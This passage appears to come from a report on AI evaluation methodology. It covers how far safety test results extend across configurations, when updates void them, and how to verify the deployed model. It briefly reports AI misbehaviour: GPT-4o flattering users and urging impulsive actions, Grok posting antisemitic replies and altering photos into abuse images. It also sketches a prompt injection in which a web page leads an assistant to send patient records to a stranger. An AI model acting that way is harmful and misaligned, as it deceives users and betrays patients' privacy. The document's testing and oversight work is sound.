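A result can extend to an untested setting when that setting can only reduce the harm in question. The clinic's output filter can block treatment advice but cannot write any. If the tester found no treatment advice in 300 conversations with the filter off, the 1% limit for that harm would also hold with the filter on. Similarly, an assistant that has no way to change the calendar cannot change the wrong booking.

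The method fails when a setting increases one risk and reduces another. Wind and colleagues compared two ways of retrieving material from Radiopaedia, a radiology reference site. Standard retrieval searched once, while agentic retrieval searched and reasoned over several rounds to write a structured report. Each figure is the share of questions on which a model made that kind of error, averaged across the 34 models.

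| Type of error | Standard retrieval | Agentic retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer that could lead to serious harm or delay | 9.6% | 10.3% |
| Wrong answer that directly supports an unsafe decision | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Wrong answer that contradicts the clinicians' evidence | 11.7% | 9.0% |
| Risky wrong answer that the model gave consistently when asked repeatedly | 5.7% | 8.0% |

The differences in the first two rows are small and could be chance, but the other two are larger. Models contradicted the evidence more often with standard retrieval and were consistently wrong more often with agentic retrieval, so a tester who chose either one as the worst case would underestimate one of these rates. Accuracy, which was slightly higher with agentic retrieval (78.1% compared with 76.0%), would not have settled the choice either.

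The same reversal can happen within one benchmark. Gringras tested a harness in which a second copy of the model criticised each answer. It raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.6% on bias questions where the passage did not contain the answer, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.9% where the passage did. The criticism may have made the models reply too often that they could not tell.

A tester who uses this method therefore needs a separate worst case for each harm, and a reason to believe that the other settings are safer, such as the fact that a filter only removes text. Without such a reason, the tester can at least run a small trial in both settings to see whether the guess about which is worse was wrong.

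### Sampling configurations at random

When no configuration is clearly the worst, an evaluator can test a random sample of them and measure how much the results differ. Suppose a company sells the appointment assistant to 400 clinics, each with its own prompt and documents. On average, the assistant answers 4% of the questions it should pass to a nurse, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between clinics.

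If the company tests *C* clinics with *n* conversations each, the standard error of its estimate, roughly the typical size of the error, is:

√(*b*²/*C* + *w*²/(*Cn*))

Here *b* is the standard deviation between clinics and *w* is the standard deviation between conversations at the same clinic. The number of conversations per clinic appears only in the second term, so testing more conversations at one clinic cannot reduce the first.

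| Test | Total conversations | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One clinic, 1,000 conversations | 1,000 | 3.1 points |
| One clinic, 100,000 conversations | 100,000 | 3.0 points |
| Ten clinics, 100 conversations each | 1,000 | 1.1 points |

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that evaluators routinely leave out the first term. In applications on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than they should have been. Larger tests made the problem worse because the reported margin of error shrank while the omitted part stayed the same.

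Messing recommends a small pilot that varies the settings likely to change in use, to find out which ones matter. In a safety test with 141 items, rewording the prompt accounted for less than 0.5% of the uncertainty in the average score, so testing more prompts alone would have done little to reduce it. Terms involving the choice of judge model accounted for 73%. Using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A larger design, at 120 times the cost, cut it by only another 5%.

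The evaluator also has to decide which settings to treat as a sample. Messing treats prompt wordings as random draws from a larger population, so the result can extend to untested wordings. Temperature and the judge model are deliberate choices, and the result covers only the temperatures and judge models used. Prompt variants must set the same task in the same format. Two phrasings of the date-of-birth rule would count as variants, but a prompt that drops the rule would not.

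Testing a few configurations gives only a rough idea of how much configurations differ. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) shows this with simulated ratings from four prompts and three models. Repeated runs of each combination agreed closely, so every configuration looked highly reliable on its own. But the estimates of how much prompts and models differed had very wide confidence intervals. Gringras had a similar problem with real data. The estimated reliability of a single combined safety score was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0 (useless) to 0.88 (very good).

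Random sampling is also poor at finding rare, dangerous configurations. If 1% of a very large set of configurations are dangerous, an evaluator must randomly sample about 300 to have a 95% chance of including one. Researchers at Princeton University recommend reporting worst-case results as well as averages. For the company with 400 clinics, that means publishing the highest failure rate in the sample as well as the mean. Each patient uses one clinic's assistant, which could have a failure rate of 10% even if the average across clinics is 4%.

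### Testing every pair of settings

A developer who controls the settings can choose combinations deliberately instead of drawing them at random. Suppose a larger version of the clinic's assistant has three possible prompts, four document stores, three levels of reasoning effort and five tools. Each tool can be on or off, which gives 2⁵ = 32 subsets, so there are 3 × 4 × 3 × 32 = 1,152 configurations. Testing each with 300 conversations would take 345,600 in total.

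Software testers often use pairwise testing when there are too many configurations to test them all. They choose a set of configurations in which every value of each setting appears at least once with every value of every other setting. Each test covers many pairs, so the set can be far smaller than the full list.

Colbourn (2004), in *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays*, gives a simple lower limit on its size, which is the product of the two largest numbers of options. If the 32 tool subsets count as a single setting, the minimum is 32 × 4 = 128 tests. If each tool counts as its own on/off setting, the two largest numbers are 4 and 3, and the minimum is 12. Both minimums are achievable here. This set of twelve includes every pair:

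| Test | Prompt | Documents | Effort | Tools switched on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | Low | Bookings, messages, payments |
| 2 | 2 | A | Medium | Messages, records |
| 3 | 3 | A | High | Records, payments, web search |
| 4 | 1 | B | Medium | Records, web search |
| 5 | 2 | B | High | Bookings, payments, web search |
| 6 | 3 | B | Low | Messages, payments |
| 7 | 1 | C | High | Messages, records |
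| 8 | 2 | C | Low | Payments, web search |
| 9 | 3 | C | Medium | Bookings, messages, web search |
| 10 | 1 | D | Low | Bookings, records, web search |
| 11 | 2 | D | Medium | Bookings, messages, payments |
| 12 | 3 | D | High | Records, payments |

The evidence for pairwise testing comes from ordinary software. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) describes a review of 109 medical device recalls. Testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw appeared only when four conditions held at once. In the software that planned operations on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft without human help, pairwise testing found over 80% of some types of bug but only about half of others.

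The twelve tests above have a serious gap of this kind. They include every pair of web search, access to records and the ability to send messages, but no test has all three. The assistant needs all three to follow instructions hidden in a web page to send a patient's records to a stranger. The 128-test version would include that combination because it covers every subset of tools.

NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* says that testing pairs of settings is not enough and recommends covering all combinations of four to six settings. By Colbourn's rule, this would take at least 72 tests for combinations of four settings and 288 for combinations of six.

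A developer can also measure how much a test set leaves out. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* proposes using the proportion of untested combinations to help estimate the remaining risk. The five tools form ten groups of three, and each group has eight on/off patterns, so there are 80 patterns in all. The twelve tests include 66 of them. The untested share, 14 of 80, is useful to report, but it isn't a probability of failure, and the 14 include the pattern that could leak patients' records.

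Pairwise testing suits AI systems less well than ordinary software. A conventional bug usually appears whenever its conditions are present, so one test of each combination can reveal it, but a language model may fail in only one conversation out of fifty. If the clinic spread 300 conversations evenly over the twelve configurations and saw no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 1% for the average of the twelve but about 11% for each one.

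Kuhn and colleagues also caution that the method may work less well when failures depend on a sequence of events, as they often do in a conversation. According to *TestifAI* (2026), such methods aim for coverage and do not predict how a system will behave in untested combinations. The twelve tests are a good way to look for problems, but they don't show that the other 1,140 configurations are safe.

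### Setting a permitted range

The clinic could instead limit which configurations anyone may run. Companies that build automated driving systems do this with an *operational design domain*, which describes the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is meant to drive. The safety claim applies within those limits, and the system should not drive itself outside them.

For the clinic's original assistant, the permitted range might be:

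- prompt version 12, with only the clinic's name and opening hours changed
- up to 100 documents, each approved by a nurse
- any subset of the three tools
- a temperature from 0 to 0.5
- output filter version 3, always on

The harness could check these settings at start-up and pass patients to a receptionist if any setting was out of range. The tester would then have a defined set of configurations to sample from and could test its extremes as the presumed worst cases. Other clinics could rely on the result if they stayed within the range and their patients were similar.

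A range of settings is harder to justify than a range of speeds. An engineer who has tested a car's brakes at 30 and 50 miles per hour has good physical reasons to expect an intermediate result at 40. Prompts can't be ordered this way, and adding three sentences can transform a model's behaviour. A permitted range should therefore list exact prompts, or a template with a few harmless blanks, and never allow "minor edits". The document rule in the clinic's range is weaker than the others because a nurse can approve a sheet's medical content without knowing how it will affect the model's output.

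Li and colleagues came closest to testing whether results hold steady within such a range. Before seeing any results, they chose 48 configurations for each of four benchmarks, all based on common practice. On a truthfulness benchmark, 23 of the 48 configurations reversed the majority ranking of two models. Among the 27 most conventional configurations, 11 still did. A claim that one system stays below a fixed failure rate might hold up better than these comparisons between models. Even so, a range that looks reasonable to an expert can be too wide for the claim.

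A claim may hold over a narrower range. When Li and colleagues used only one of their two scoring methods on that benchmark, the three models ranked in the same order under all 12 remaining configurations. But Li and colleagues warn that anyone who chooses the range can game it by looking at the results and then removing settings until the claim appears to hold. The evaluator should publish the range before testing and, if the results suggest a narrower one, test that range with new conversations.

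## Which changes to a system end the coverage of an evaluation

The clinic can keep its own settings within a permitted range, but it can't control the provider's settings, and its staff will want to improve the assistant. After each change, someone has to decide whether the June result still covers the system that patients are using. Outsiders often don't know that this decision is needed, because the product's name stays the same.

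### Changes behind an unchanged name

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to several training changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

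The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about a day. Within five days, the name "GPT-4o" had referred to at least three configurations: the old weights, the new weights, and the new weights with a revised prompt. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

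OpenAI tested the new version before release. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and launched anyway. A rule requiring a re-test after every change of weights would not have prevented the launch, because OpenAI's tests did not measure the behaviour that had changed.

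The case of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, is harder to reconstruct. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could have Grok alter photos of real people with a short text request, and some used it to undress children in photos. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. In January 2026, X announced technical measures to stop Grok from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, DW reported. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, note that it is still unclear which model version produced the images and which one X deployed to fix the problem. Without that information, nobody outside the company can tell whether a test of Grok from that winter covered the system before or after the fix.

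xAI had already traced two failures in 2025 to Grok's instructions. On 14 May someone changed the chatbot's prompt on X without authorisation, and Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In the company statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said that the change had bypassed its code review. It promised to publish its prompts and to prevent employees from editing them without review.

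In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update to upstream code had added outdated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. The company identified the lines responsible by removing lines one at a time. They included instructions not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and to reflect the tone of the post being answered. Reviewing edits to the main prompt would probably not have caught this, because the update was to other code. A reviewer has to check the full text the model receives.

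The faults that degraded Claude's output in August and September 2025 were in Anthropic's serving stack. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), a routing error affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, a misconfiguration corrupted some output from three models, and a compiler bug disrupted token selection in Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that internal checks did not catch the faults right away and that Anthropic identified them only after numerous user reports. Anthropic then needed more time to establish the extent of the damage. Its public incident notices, *Model output quality* (2025), described two faults on 9 September and added another affected model three days later, and its final account listed three faults.

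In March and April 2026, three more changes made Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, perform worse even though its models stayed the same. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists a lower default reasoning effort, a caching bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and a new line in the system prompt that limited the length of replies.

| Incident | Layer that changed | What earlier evaluations could no longer support |
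|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Weights, then system prompt | Claims about flattery or the treatment of distressed users |
| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt | Claims about political bias |
| Grok, July 2025 | Instructions inserted by other code | Claims about hate speech |
| Claude, August–September 2025 | Serving stack | Claims about accuracy for the affected models and dates |
| Grok, winter 2025–26 | Image editing and its safeguards, exact versions unclear | Claims about illegal images on X |
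| Claude Code, March–April 2026 | Reasoning effort, harness and system prompt | Claims about coding quality, especially in resumed sessions |

GPT-4o was the only case in which the company attributed the problem to new training, so a rule that required re-testing only for new weights would have missed most of these incidents. These are only the incidents that became public, so they are a poor guide to how often such changes happen. Anthropic described the faults in its systems as losses of quality and did not report whether they affected refusals.

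### Assurance continuity

Common Criteria has had a procedure for changed products for more than twenty years. Common Criteria's *Assurance Continuity* (2021) gives its purpose as getting assured products to customers in a timely and efficient way, which full evaluations of every version would prevent. It works as follows:

1. The developer writes an impact analysis report, which lists the changes to the certified product and works out how each affects the evidence behind the certificate.
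2. The developer classifies the overall change as minor or major. A minor change leaves the assurance intact, and the developer can show this without a new outside evaluation. Anything else is major.
3. For a minor change, the national scheme reviews the analysis and publishes a maintenance report. It also adds the new version to a list called the maintenance addendum.
4. For a major change, a laboratory re-evaluates the product, reusing earlier results where they still apply, and the scheme can issue a new certificate.

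Whether a change is major or minor depends on its effect on security, not on how much code it alters. If MauveCorp redesigns every report screen in its database for version 5.13, the change could be minor even though it alters thousands of lines. Changing one line of the password check for version 5.14 would almost certainly be major.

Under Common Criteria's *Assurance Continuity* (2004), an early version of the rules, a certified product's assurance also applies to a maintained version, but the scheme does not issue an updated certificate. Maintenance also does not change the certificate's expiry date, according to IPA's *Impact Analysis Report Preparation Guidance*, written for Japan's scheme.

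Many small changes can add up to a large one. IPA therefore tells developers who use maintenance repeatedly to compare each new version with both the originally certified product and the previous version. AI developers need the same rule. If the clinic accepted any edit that raised the rate of harmful actions by less than half a percentage point, ten edits could add almost five points, and each would pass the check.

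Developers and laboratories find it hard to classify changes as minor or major. atsec's *A multi-level model for Common Criteria certificate maintenance* calls this a great challenge, even though the US scheme publishes definitions and examples of both. Products also change while the laboratory is still testing them, and Patel notes that a new build can invalidate weeks of recorded evidence.

Security patches are the hardest case, because attackers can exploit a flaw long before a certification scheme has processed the fix. Until the scheme does so, customers can either install the patch and run an uncertified version, or keep the certified version with its known flaw. Patching is clearly better for most customers, because a certificate is of little use once attackers know how to break the product, and the patched version has probably kept most of the properties that the laboratory checked.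 But a customer whose contract requires a certified version may not be able to install the patch until then.

The European Union's scheme, the EUCC, tries to remove this dilemma by having the laboratory evaluate the patching procedure in advance. The rules are in Annex IV of Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482. The laboratory examines how the vendor develops and releases patches and whether the product's update mechanism works. The vendor can then use the approved procedure in three situations, and must notify or submit the patch within five working days:

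- If the patch affects only functions outside the target of evaluation, the vendor reports it and the certificate stays as it is.
- If the patch is a minor change of a kind agreed in advance, the laboratory reviews it and the certification body updates the certificate as needed.
- If the patch fixes a confirmed vulnerability with critical effects, the vendor may release it while the laboratory re-evaluates the product.

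The last of these lets customers protect themselves first and restores the formal assurance afterwards. An AI provider could use it for an urgent change such as OpenAI's emergency prompt edit, where waiting for a full evaluation would have done more harm. The EUCC also allows an unchanged product to be reassessed, because new kinds of attack can weaken an old result. A newly published jailbreak could do the same to an AI system's evaluation.

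### What the law treats as the same system

The Grok case is already testing one legal trigger for a new assessment. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services each year and before deploying functions likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The second requirement depends on a function's likely effect on risk, whether or not the platform's name, model or code has changed. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced proceedings on 26 January, partly to determine whether X submitted such an assessment for Grok's functions before deploying them.

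Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and argues that they should have covered it, either as part of X's service or as a related system. If the Commission agrees, platforms would find it harder to exclude an integrated chatbot from their own assessments.

In early December 2026, almost a year after the images spread, neither the Commission nor Ofcom, the UK regulator, had closed its case or ruled on whether X should have reassessed its risks. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) records that the regulator narrowed its investigation in October to X's duties on illegal content and had not yet issued provisional findings.

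The EU AI Act has a more general test for changed systems. A conformity assessment checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 3(23), a change to a system already on the market or in service is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment, and it either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. A substantially modified high-risk system needs a new assessment, and if another company makes the modification, that company takes on the provider's duties.

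A system legally remains the same after changes that the provider planned and assessed at the start, even large ones. An unplanned change makes it a different system only if it affects compliance or purpose. Providers therefore have a good reason to plan ahead, but they must still judge whether an unplanned prompt edit has affected compliance, which they often can't know without testing.

The clinic's assistant probably falls outside this rule because booking appointments is not a high-risk use under the Act, though deciding which emergency patients need care first would be. The rule has had little practical effect so far even for high-risk systems, since EU lawmakers postponed the first of these duties from August 2026 to December 2027.

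The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models treat everything a provider does to a model after its main training run as part of the same model's life. On that reading, the sycophantic GPT-4o was a later stage of the same model. Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if the change is significant, and the guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the original training compute. That threshold determines who has legal duties, but it is a poor guide to safety because harmless fine-tuning of the kind that weakened refusals in Cao and colleagues' tests takes a tiny fraction of that compute.

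The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the Act, is better suited to deciding when to test again. Its safety chapter covers the most advanced models, and companies that sign it agree to update their report on a model when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the case for accepting the model's risks. Examples include further training, new tools, more computing power per answer, new integrations and serious incidents. If the company itself makes such a change, it must finish the new assessment before release. Companies must also generally update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months.

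The code allows a lighter process for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has fully assessed. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and the company must foresee no materially different way for it to cause the harm and know of no difference in its design, behaviour or safeguards that is likely to raise the risk. This seems reasonable for dangerous capabilities, where a weaker model usually poses less risk. It is less reliable for propensity, because a company may not know that a model's behaviour differs. For example, OpenAI's automated tests gave it little reason to suspect such a difference before the GPT-4o launch.

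California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to frontier models, which are models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Ristea and Mavroudis summarise the law as requiring developers to disclose and justify any "substantial modification", but the statute does not define how much modification is substantial. Instead, each large developer must explain how it decides in its published safety framework, so two developers could make the same kind of update and only one might have to publish a new report.

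### How developers decide when to re-test

Some companies' safety frameworks have called for new tests after a set increase in compute or a set period of fine-tuning progress. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic required a comprehensive assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one assessed. That meant a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better training methods, or six months of accumulated improvements from fine-tuning and elicitation. Google DeepMind's original framework, from May 2024, aimed for new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic has since reorganised its policy around regular risk reports.

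OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 comes closer to an impact analysis. Besides new frontier models, it covers any significant change in how the company deploys an existing model, such as releasing the weights or allowing customers to fine-tune it, if the change makes the earlier reports no longer reasonably applicable. It covers smaller updates only when they bring an unexpectedly large increase in capability.

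Numerical thresholds are easy to check and hard to dispute, but a change in deployment can fall below all of them. OpenAI's test catches more kinds of change but depends more on the company's judgement. Both approaches were designed mainly for catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons, so neither would probably require new tests if a model became more flattering.

The companies' promises after incidents are more useful for everyday changes. OpenAI said it would treat behavioural problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, and would add sycophancy to its release tests. Anthropic committed to running a broad set of evaluations on each affected model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to using gradual releases and a waiting period for any change that might make the model less capable. Anthropic's commitment is much closer to what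 the clinic needs than a threshold based on compute, though it covers only one product and is mainly meant to protect quality.

### Three changes to the clinic's assistant

The clinic could adopt a rule based on the claims in its configuration statement. For every change, someone asks which claims depend on the altered part and whether the change makes a new kind of harm possible. The clinic can skip testing only if there is a specific reason, other than the edit being small, why the change cannot make any listed harm more likely. A new colour for the chat window, for example, would not need testing.

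Suppose the clinic first rewords its prompt to sound friendlier. It keeps every rule, so the list of harms stays the same. But rewording a few sentences can change safety results, and nobody can tell from reading the new prompt whether it will. The June result still covers prompt version 12 but provides no upper limit for version 13.

The clinic could start with a *regression suite*, a fixed set of tests that developers rerun after each change to see whether anything has got worse. If it ran 60 conversations with the new prompt and saw no harmful actions, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be about 4.9%, compared with about 1% in June. If the new prompt had raised the true failure rate to 3%, there would be an 84% chance of seeing at least one failure in 60 conversations. This evidence may be enough for a trial with a few patients. To claim a limit of 1% for version 13, the clinic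 would need about 300 new conversations with no harmful actions. The suite should also include ordinary questions, in case the friendlier prompt makes the assistant refuse more or help less.

Next, the clinic adds a tool that takes payments. The assistant can now charge the wrong patient or the wrong amount. The 300 conversations in June provide no evidence about these errors, and the statement's definition of a harmful action doesn't mention money, so the clinic has to rewrite that definition before it can design a test.

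The payment tool also affects parts of the system that the clinic has not changed. The harness retries a failed tool call up to twice, so if a payment goes through but its confirmation is lost, the patient could pay up to three times. The developer needs to give each payment a unique number so that the payment company can reject duplicates. Leaving hostile users out of the test was already questionable, and it is much harder to defend when tricking the system could earn someone money.

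The clinic also needs to repeat the booking tests. Merely having a tool available can make a model refuse less often, so the new tool could affect how the assistant handles requests unrelated to payments. The clinic should therefore rerun the full set of tests, including tests with attackers and tests for the new harms.

The third change comes from the provider, which announces that it will retire the clinic's model snapshot. The developer then has to name a new one. Every claim about what the model writes depends on the weights, so none of the conversations from June counts towards a limit for the new system. The clinic can reuse its test questions, scoring rules and checks on who may edit documents, but it has to run the whole test again.

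A new snapshot can force other changes. It may not accept temperature and top-p, in which case reasoning effort replaces those two entries in the statement. It may also write longer answers, and the 800-token limit would then cut off the end of patients' instructions. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote much more than its predecessor and spent weeks adjusting Claude Code to suit it. One adjustment was the prompt line that made coding worse. The clinic should choose its new prompt first and test it together with the new snapshot, finishing before the provider switches off the old snapshot so that it doesn't have to use an untested assistant or go without one.

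Moving the date-of-birth check into ordinary code would also reduce re-testing, because that claim would still hold after a change of prompt or snapshot as long as the code and the tools' permissions stayed the same. Patel similarly advises makers of certified products to structure updates so that patches touch as few evaluated functions as possible, and to tell customers which kinds of update keep the product in its evaluated configuration.

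### When updates come too often to test

People often object that AI systems change too often for this to work. Patel accepts this objection for conventional certification of software with weekly or daily releases, because a months-long evaluation would certify a build that customers no longer use. Hosted models have the same problem, and their providers may be changing several layers at once.

For a small system, retesting takes less work than the objection suggests. Suppose the clinic changes something every week and a tester needs five minutes for each conversation. Running all 300 conversations after every change would take 1,300 hours a year. Running the full test twice a year and a 60-conversation suite after each of the other 50 changes would take 300 hours. That is still a lot for a clinic, but software could run most of the conversations and compare the calendar with the expected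 result, so a person would only have to read the doubtful ones.

Regression suites have weaknesses that more computing power won't fix. One is that they need many tasks to detect a small effect. The length limit in Claude Code's prompt passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found the damage only when it removed prompt lines one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. A developer would need about 2,900 independent tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success rate from 80% to 77%, at the usual 5% significance level. Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce that number considerably.

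A suite also catches only the problems its writers thought to test for. The caching bug in Claude Code appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and it got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and use by Anthropic's own staff. The clinic could easily miss a similar bug, because testers tend to finish a conversation in one sitting, while patients leave and come back after lunch. The clinic should therefore add a test case after every incident and keep some new conversations hidden from the developer, so that nobody tunes the prompt to known cases.

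Another proposal is to agree on changes before making them. In the United States, the maker of a medical device that uses AI can submit a *predetermined change control plan* to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan describes the intended changes, their risks, how the maker will test each change, and what result each test must achieve. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. The EUCC's agreed minor changes and the AI Act's exemption for planned changes work similarly.

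The clinic's plan might allow a nurse to replace a preparation sheet, provided that the assistant then completes 60 conversations, 20 of them about the new sheet, without a harmful action. If the assistant fails, the clinic restores the old sheet the same day. Writing down the pass mark in advance is the most valuable part of the plan, because people under pressure to release something can usually find a reason to excuse a bad result. OpenAI's decision to launch GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts shows how hard such results can be to judge. But the plan can't cover changes the clinic doesn't expect, such as the provider's changes to its serving stack.

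The most ambitious idea is to certify the release process instead of each release. Patel raises the possibility of certifying the pipeline that produces the software and testing occasional builds, but says no version of this is workable yet for a certification scheme. ISCI WG1's more limited *Proposal for new SAR components and Packages in CC for Patch Management* would add patch management requirements to Common Criteria and have certifiers assess some of them when inspecting the vendor's site.

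Certifying the process would suit AI providers, since they already have release procedures that an outsider could inspect. An inspector could check whether anyone can change a prompt without review, which was the weakness behind Grok's failure in May 2025. But a bad system can still pass through a sound process. OpenAI released one in April 2025 after automated tests, expert testing and a trial with users, all of which would probably have impressed an inspector.

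Occasional checks on individual releases would also miss most failures. If a provider makes 50 releases a year, two of them are faulty, and an evaluator tests five at random, the chance of testing at least one faulty release is about 19%. Choosing the riskiest releases would improve that chance, if the provider identified them honestly in its own impact analyses.

A combination of these methods seems better than any one of them. An outside evaluator could inspect the release process once a year and test major changes in full, while the developer runs a regression suite on everything else under a plan it published in advance. Frequent updates are a good reason not to demand a full evaluation every week, but they don't justify presenting an old result as if it covered the current system. Even when the clinic can't afford another test, it can take a few minutes to write "last fully tested: build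 1.4.2, 12 June 2026" and list the changes since then.

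## How to check that the deployed system is the one evaluated

The clinic can give the date of its last full test and list the changes it knows about since then. But the provider could have altered its serving stack in July without announcing it, and patients cannot check the clinic's list. To know whether the June result applies to the assistant they are using, people need a name that refers to a single configuration and evidence that the assistant is running that configuration.

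### When a name refers to a single configuration

In Ristea and Mavroudis's formal account, a model name is an *identifier* that *resolves* to a configuration, meaning that anyone who uses the name reaches that configuration. Let *r*(*i*; *c*) be the configuration that identifier *i* resolves to on occasion *c*, such as a request from a certain user, region and date. The reference is *stable* over a context *C*, such as all requests from Europe in 2026, if *r*(*i*; *c*) is the same for every occasion in *C*. A safety claim is *bound* in that context only if the reference is stable and the name still resolves to a system.

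A safety claim that hasn't been tied to the deployed system may still be true. The clinic's June result combines two assertions: that some configuration completed 300 conversations without a harmful action, and that patients who use the assistant today reach that configuration. Running more conversations in June would have strengthened the first assertion but not the second.

Some names in Git are more stable than others. A branch, such as "main", moves forward whenever a developer saves new work to it, so an auditor's claim about "main" can be out of date within an hour. A tag, such as "v1.4.2", marks a release and normally stays put, but a developer can move or delete it. A commit hash always refers to the same version, because Git computes it from the saved content.

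An alias for a hosted model works like a Git branch, in that the version it points to can change. A dated snapshot works like a Git tag, because it stays fixed only if the provider keeps its promise not to change it. Hosted models generally have no equivalent of a commit hash, which would let users check that they are getting the exact version evaluated.

### OpenAI's system fingerprints

The closest available check was probably `system_fingerprint`, a field that OpenAI returned with each reply and said identified the backend configuration. Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether it could serve as a stable reference. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they repeatedly sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names in batches of 100 requests. They kept the temperature at 0 and didn't change the random seed, account or location, so any variation in the field had to come from OpenAI's side.

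Among the 69,600 values collected, the number of distinct values per name ranged from 37, for a GPT-4o snapshot from May 2024, to 223, for the alias "gpt-4.1". The most common value for each name appeared in only 7.2% to 18.8% of that name's replies. Values also varied for dated snapshots, with 163 distinct values for the one behind "gpt-4.1".

The field did carry some information. The alias "gpt-4o" shared 121 (94%) of the August 2024 snapshot's values, which fits OpenAI's documentation that the alias pointed to that snapshot. But an evaluator who wrote down one value in March could not have used it to recognise the same system in May.

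The study does not show that the models' behaviour changed, because it analysed the field's values rather than the models' replies. A new value might mark a different chip or a software update that had no effect on any reply. The researchers define a reference as unstable only if the name reaches *materially* different configurations, and the field's values don't show whether a difference is material. Their conclusion that none of the six names resolves stably enough therefore goes further than the evidence. They did establish that customers could not use the field to find out whether a configuration had materially changed. OpenAI has since marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer interface.

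Four methods can provide better evidence than a name or a provider's label.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Whom the checker must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | The weight files | A short fingerprint to compare | Whoever computes it on the machine that runs the model |
| Comparison of replies | Replies from a reference copy and from the running system | A statistical verdict of "different" or "no difference found" | The source of the reference replies |
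| Attestation | Hashes of the software and data loaded into secure hardware | A signed report | The hardware's maker or cloud operator, and the software it measures |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The provider's sealed record of its model and of one calculation | A proof that anyone can check | The cryptography and the checking software |

### Hashes of open weights

If the clinic ran an open model on its own server, it could hash the weight files there and compare the result with its configuration statement. A prototype in *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) automates this. The developer hashes and signs the weights after fine-tuning, and the server checks the hash and signature before it loads them. The check takes little more time than reading the files.

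Checking the hash of the weights is unreliable if the clinic can't inspect the machine, because a remote host could return the official hash while running a smaller model. Even with the official weights, the deployed system can differ from the one evaluated, because serving software may round the weights after loading them or compress the key-value cache. Gemma 2 9B refused far fewer harmful prompts with a 2-bit cache, and a check of the weights would not have detected that change.

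### Comparing replies

Customers of a hosted model can compare its replies with those of a copy they trust, but they can't expect exact matches. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) put 100 questions to their own copies of two open models and to several hosts. Even though they always took the most likely token, no host's outputs exactly matched those of their own copies.

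Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole sets of replies instead. For each pair of replies to the same prompt, they count the positions where both have the same token. Leaving aside a scaling factor, their measure of the difference between two sources is:

average agreement within the reference + average agreement within the API − 2 × average agreement between them

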